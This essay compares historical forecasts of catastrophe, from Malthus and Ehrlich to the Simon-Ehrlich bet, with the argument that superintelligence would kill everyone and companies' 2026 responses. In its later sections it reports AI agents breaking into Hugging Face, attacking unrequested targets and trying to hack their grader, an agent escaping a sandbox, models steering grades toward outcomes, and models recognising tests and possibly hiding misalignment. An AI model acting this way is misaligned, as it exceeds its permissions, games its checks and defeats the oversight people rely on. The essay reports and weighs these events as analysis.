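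When forecasters have a track record, their past errors are a better guide than their motives. The heads of AI companies have the most obvious conflict of interest, but Benjamin Todd found that what they promised took at most three times as long as they said. Readers can correct for a bias of that size by multiplying the promised time, which is more useful than ignoring the executives.

Forecasters can also be judged by how they respond to criticism. In the preface to the *Essay*, Malthus promised that he would "gladly retract his present opinions" if abler men removed the difficulty he raised, even in theory. After Godwin's first reply, he added moral restraint to his list of checks, but he never retracted his opinions.

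## Forecasts of catastrophe from Malthus to AI

Malthus predicted that the misery people already knew would keep coming back, not that an apocalypse was coming. Yet many people now remember him as a prophet of doom. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) lists his "population apocalypse" among the predictions of catastrophe that proved wrong, along with Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000.

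Later forecasters have often copied the form of Malthus's argument, in which one quantity, such as population, grows faster than another that people need, such as food, and nobody adjusts in time. Malthus wrote that no "efforts of reason" would let humanity escape.

Forecasts of catastrophe that project a need outgrowing its supply depend mostly on the claim that people will not adjust. Malthus was wrong about both food and births because he misjudged how people would respond as food became scarce.

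### Ehrlich and *The Limits to Growth*

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments started. He also said he would take "even money" that England would not exist in 2000, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). *betting planet revisited* (2011) reports that he expected an "age of scarcity" to trap America by 1985.

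Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, far fewer than the hundreds of millions Ehrlich had forecast. Two changes that he underrated were already under way when he wrote. Indian farmers had begun sowing the short-stemmed wheat that Norman Borlaug bred in Mexico, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. The world's population growth rate also peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2% a year, and has since fallen below 1%.

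*The Limits to Growth* (1972) presented a computer model linking population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the model, and Donella Meadows was the book's lead author. The team concluded that if the trends of the time continued, growth would end within a hundred years, probably in a sudden fall in both population and industry. When they doubled the resources in the model, pollution caused the collapse instead of resource depletion.

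Society collapsed in the model because signs of harm appeared late. Pollution does some of its damage decades after its release, and a young population keeps growing for a generation after couples start having smaller families. This explains better than Malthus did why people might not adjust in time, because it applies even to sensible people who act as soon as they see the harm. The team also ran versions in which people limited births and industrial growth early, and these settled at a comfortable standard of living. The book's warning was therefore conditional, and the hundred years it covered don't end until 2072.

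Its figures for metals have not held up. The team calculated that the copper reserves known at the time, about 308 million tonnes, would last 21 years if consumption kept growing, and that five times as much would last 48 years. Miners have since extracted more than twice that original amount, and known reserves now stand at about a billion tonnes. Reserves include only the ore that companies have found and can mine at a profit, so they grow when prices rise or techniques improve. The Earth's copper is limited, but the limit is undefined, like the limit on a carnation's size, and the known reserves were a poor guide to it.

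### A bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought shortages would end on their own, because they raise prices, and higher prices lead people to use less, look for new supplies and find substitutes. He challenged environmental scientists to bet against him and, according to Donella Meadows, let them pick any resource and any future date.

Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted the bet. Simon first proposed a stake of $10,000, according to HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*, but the contract of 6 October 1980 was for $1,000, with $200 each on chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the metals' inflation-adjusted price had risen by September 1990, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price had fallen.

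The world gained more than 800 million people in those ten years, and all five metals became cheaper. Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07. HumanProgress puts the real fall in the basket's price at 36%. The cheque was for more than 36% of the $1,000 stake because Ehrlich paid in 1990 dollars, and consumer prices had risen by about 58%. It was worth some $365 in 1980 dollars.

The Daily Omnivore's *Simon–Ehrlich Wager* (2013) quotes a statement on Ehrlich's website that he and his colleagues knew the metals "were not critical indicators" and had said so at the time. This objection has some merit, since his main fear was hunger. But Simon's offer also covered grain, and Ehrlich chose the metals.

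A better criticism is that ten years is too short. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data compared prices decade by decade since 1900 and found that each man would have won about half the time. *betting planet revisited* reports that the basket cost more in 2011 than in 1980, so Ehrlich would have won a bet that ended then. Over a decade, prices mostly follow booms, recessions and wars. Suppose that prices fall in half of all decades if Simon is right about the long run, and in a quarter of them if Ehrlich is. Someone who initially thought both men equally likely to be right should then be only 67% confident in Simon after one decade of falling prices.

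Simon was right about metals, but he was lucky to win the bet in 1990. The longer record is much stronger evidence for his view. The world now mines 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel, yet the real prices of both are not very different from what they were then.

Simon then offered to raise the stake to $20,000 on any resources Ehrlich liked. Ehrlich proposed a bet that temperatures would rise, but the two had not agreed on a new bet when Simon died in 1998. Ehrlich would have won the temperature bet, since the world has warmed by more than half a degree since 1990. People adjust quickly to a shortage when it raises costs for those who can do something about it. When copper runs short, everyone who buys it pays more and has a reason to use less or find a substitute. A factory owner usually pays nothing extra for emissions that warm the planet, and so has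 little reason to stop them.

### The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. Two reviews, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* and Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), set out the book's reasoning in detail. That reasoning rests on six premises.

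1. Someone will build superintelligence unless governments prevent it. Companies want the profits, AI can speed up AI research, and no law of physics keeps machines below the human level.

2. It will have goals. Yudkowsky and Soares don't mean feelings. A chess program defends its queen and lays traps as if it wanted to win, because training rewarded moves that led to winning. They expect the same of any machine trained to succeed at difficult tasks.

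3. Its makers won't be able to choose those goals. Engineers write an ordinary program line by line, but they grow a language model by adjusting billions of numbers that nobody can read. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, and humans ended up wanting ice cream. Training an AI to be helpful could likewise leave it with wants that nobody intended.

4. Almost any other goal is fatal to us. MIRI argues in *The problem* (2025) that "most possible goals" of a superintelligence would be very bad for people. It needn't hate anyone. It might use up the oxygen, overheat the planet with its machinery, or remove humans because they could build a rival.

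5. It would win a conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. A superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories.

6. Nobody would get a second try. Developers can safely test only an AI too weak to kill them, and what they learn from it may not hold for a stronger one.

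Much of this argument repeats the utopian one. Premise 1 relies on feedback and on the lack of any known limit, as Condorcet's argument did. Premise 5 assumes that skill in some fields extends to all the others and that slow experiments won't delay a sufficiently intelligent system for long. Amodei makes the same assumptions to predict a century of progress in biology in ten years. Anyone who doubts his forecast because cells take time to grow should also doubt premise 5, though not as much, because a weapon doesn't have to pass a trial showing that it helps patients without harming them, as a new drug does.

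The rest of the argument follows Malthus's: AI's abilities race ahead, alignment lags behind them as food lagged behind population, and nobody adjusts in time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes the same race in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer, mostly by helping to build its successors, and that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. But he thinks companies can slow down enough for alignment to catch up. He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on roughly the same question that divided Godwin and Malthus, whether people will restrain themselves.

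### Replies to the extinction argument

Yudkowsky and Soares are almost certain of their conclusion, which is hard to justify when their argument depends on six premises. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is only 53%. For that chance to reach 95%, each premise would need a probability above 99%.

Optimism also depends on several things all going right. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a defender of the book argues that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that they all will, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answers that a 10% chance is not what the book argues for. Both are right, and the smaller number matters more for what governments should do, since a 10% chance of crashing is enough to keep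 an aircraft on the ground while engineers investigate.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the broadest reply. They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. They argue that a better model gives nobody power until people build products on it and trust those products with real decisions, which organisations do slowly, especially where mistakes can be deadly. Even if alignment remains unsolved, people can control AI by limiting what systems can access, monitoring them, and building in ways to shut them down. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence, such as confining AI to a few licensed companies, would concentrate power and leave society less able to recover from accidents.

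They have been largely right about jobs, where AI has spread much more slowly than its test scores have risen. But slow adoption does little to protect people from AI that can cause harm before anyone adopts it. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, while the company was still evaluating them. The break-in did not depend on any customer trusting the agents. By Amodei's account, they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was minimal and nobody was hurt, so the incident also fits the view that an AI can behave badly and still be far from deadly.

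Some critics attack premise 2. The reviewer at The Argument says the book barely defends the idea that a superintelligence must have long-term goals, when a company might build one that only answers questions. That may be possible, but companies are selling agents that act on their own, because customers will pay for them. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* makes a similar objection and then reports evidence against it. In a 2026 Anthropic experiment, models graded transcripts. When researchers told them that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, they gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When positive grades led to punishment instead, they gave them 3% of the time. The models were adjusting their grades to bring about an outcome, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by wanting. But the outcome was sparing somebody harm, which is much less alien than the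 goals the two men fear.

Transformer's *Book Review* objects to premise 4 on the grounds that humans keep monkeys around although we could eliminate them. But the example supports the premise more than the objection, because about 60% of primate species are at risk of extinction even though nobody is trying to exterminate them. The main reason is that people want their forests for farms and timber. The monkeys that do best are the ones that some people care about, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could train a superintelligence to care.

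Premise 3 is the hardest to settle. Kraus points out that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and change course, as AI developers can. AI could also speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust with it, and that people couldn't tell its good solutions from its bad ones. Their objection would be convincing only if AI had to supply a complete solution to be useful. A weaker AI could still check experiments or watch other AIs, and people can test whether it catches a fault they planted.

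Without premise 6, people could learn from failures at every other step. Clara Collier argues in the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's scenario needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI of human-level generality and the systems before it. Kraus makes the same criticism. If each generation is only a little stronger than the last, some misaligned system will try something harmful and fail before any can succeed.

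Kraus also finds the book's illustrative story implausible because the people in it hardly react. An AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis as soon as its training ends, yet its makers run no real safety tests and the world has no meaningful AI rules. Real events now allow a rough comparison. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. By then, outside evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had already stopped its most advanced training once.

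### How companies responded in 2026

OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models altogether, because an agent had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company says it did this "at a real competitive cost".

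Amodei had called for slower progress that September and promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to protect the model from theft and work on its alignment. He said American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. More than 100 employees are moving to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

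On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's own figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

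Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but he saw three problems with using perplexity. One is that perplexity, or "loss" in its logarithmic form, describes a model after it has learned from text but before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

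The other two problems are ways companies could respond to a limit. They could change their training so that the loss looked worse but the model was just as capable. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He also wants companies to track what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

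All this happened within five months of the break-in at Hugging Face, which is evidence against the expectation that society will sleepwalk into superintelligence. But the measures are small and voluntary. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a model are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing, which went ahead in November.

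The waiting period is short, too. In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Michael Parekh cites Reuters' report that Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen each round by at most 8%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by a third to a half. Both effects would be smaller in practice because the previous model would still help during the wait. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost much.

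Incentives are the main reason to doubt that companies will do enough. A farmer who bought fertilizer got the bigger harvest himself, but a company that slows down takes the whole loss and shares the added safety with everyone, including the competitors who overtake it. In this respect AI is more like global warming than a copper shortage, so it probably needs rules that bind all the companies at once. Several bills are before Congress, but none has passed. Amodei himself, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

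### Warnings and second chances

Famine has visible warning signs, since prices rise and people grow thin before they die, and a famine in one place leaves people elsewhere alive to learn from it. After more than five million Indians starved in the late 1870s, the British government in India drew up famine codes, which told officials what signs to look for and how to organise relief. The codes failed in Bengal in 1943, when the authorities never formally declared a famine and two to three million people died, but people were again left to learn from the failure. Häggström argues that trial and error has served humanity well for this reason. When an inventor died in a crash, others could improve the design, but a misaligned superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

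This also affects how strong a record of failed forecasts is as evidence. If people on each of 1,000 planets hear ten forecasts of extinction, and each forecast has a 10% chance of coming true, people will survive on about 350 of the planets, where all ten forecasts will have failed. On another 1,000 planets, where the forecasts were nonsense, the inhabitants will have the same record. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can count their own survival as evidence that they live on a safe planet. But survivors can look for disasters that killed many people without killing everyone, because these should be more common on the dangerous planets.

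The argument about planets doesn't excuse Malthus or Ehrlich, because people would have survived a famine of the size Ehrlich predicted and remembered that he was right. His failure is therefore evidence that forecasters who compare two curves underrate how people adjust. Yudkowsky has a failed forecast to explain too. The Guardian notes that he once expected nanotechnology, machines built atom by atom, to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Nobody could have survived to see that forecast come true, but nobody had built the machines by 2010, so he was wrong about the technology and the world didn't merely get lucky. The reviewer fairly concludes that someone can be overconfident and a serial doom-monger and "still be right".

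Even a long run of failed forecasts leaves more risk than people tend to assume. Condorcet's contemporary Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that if something has never happened in n tries, and nothing else is known, the chance that it will happen next time is 1/(n + 2). After 20 failed forecasts of ruin, that is 1 in 22, or 4.5%. The estimate is crude, and there are usually better grounds for judging a particular forecast. But 4.5% is a large risk by the standards of nuclear regulators, who aim for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of serious damage to a reactor's core.

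Extinction would give no second chance, but many smaller accidents might come before it as warnings, and the Hugging Face break-in looks like one. The chance of such warnings depends on how suddenly AI improves, which is the subject of the dispute over discontinuity. Developers will see misaligned systems fail many times if AI's abilities grow in small steps, but they may not if one generation leaps far ahead.

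AI also poses a difficulty that hunger did not, because a misaligned model could hide the danger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. A misaligned model with that ability would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to act otherwise, so an absence of incidents would be weak reassurance.

### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

If people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning can look like a false alarm to someone who considers only the outcome. The sociologist Robert Merton called a forecast that prevents its own fulfillment a suicidal prophecy, the opposite of a self-fulfilling one. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over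 Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to phase the gases out. They have since eliminated about 99%, and scientists expect the layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

The Y2K warnings are harder to judge because companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software before 1 January 2000, when very little went wrong. But little went wrong in countries that had spent far less, such as Italy, so the warnings probably prevented some failures but also exaggerated the danger. Comparing places that responded differently to a warning is usually the only way to tell whether it worked or was mistaken.

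False alarms also harm people. Fear of overpopulation helped to justify India's sterilisation of about six million men in 1976, many of them under coercion, and China's one-child policy, which lasted from 1980 to 2015. Births were already falling in both countries. The worldwide ban on advanced AI that Yudkowsky and Soares want would delay any cures AI could bring. If the danger turned out to be small, people waiting for those cures would have suffered needlessly.

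Forecasts of catastrophe can also make it more likely. Amodei calls the belief that catastrophe is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling", since people who think nothing can be done have no reason to take precautions. The belief that superintelligence is inevitable can be self-fulfilling too. The reviewer at The Argument describes people in AI companies who reason that if somebody is going to build it, it had better be them. When several companies think this way, each gives the others reason to believe that somebody will build it.

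Forecasts of AI catastrophe would be easier to grade if forecasters predicted what AI will be able to do, as well as what it will do if nobody acts. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, doing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That period ends between March and September 2027. If companies respond well, no such disaster will happen, but evaluators could still test this forecast by releasing a swarm into a sealed copy of a typical network and counting the machines it captures.
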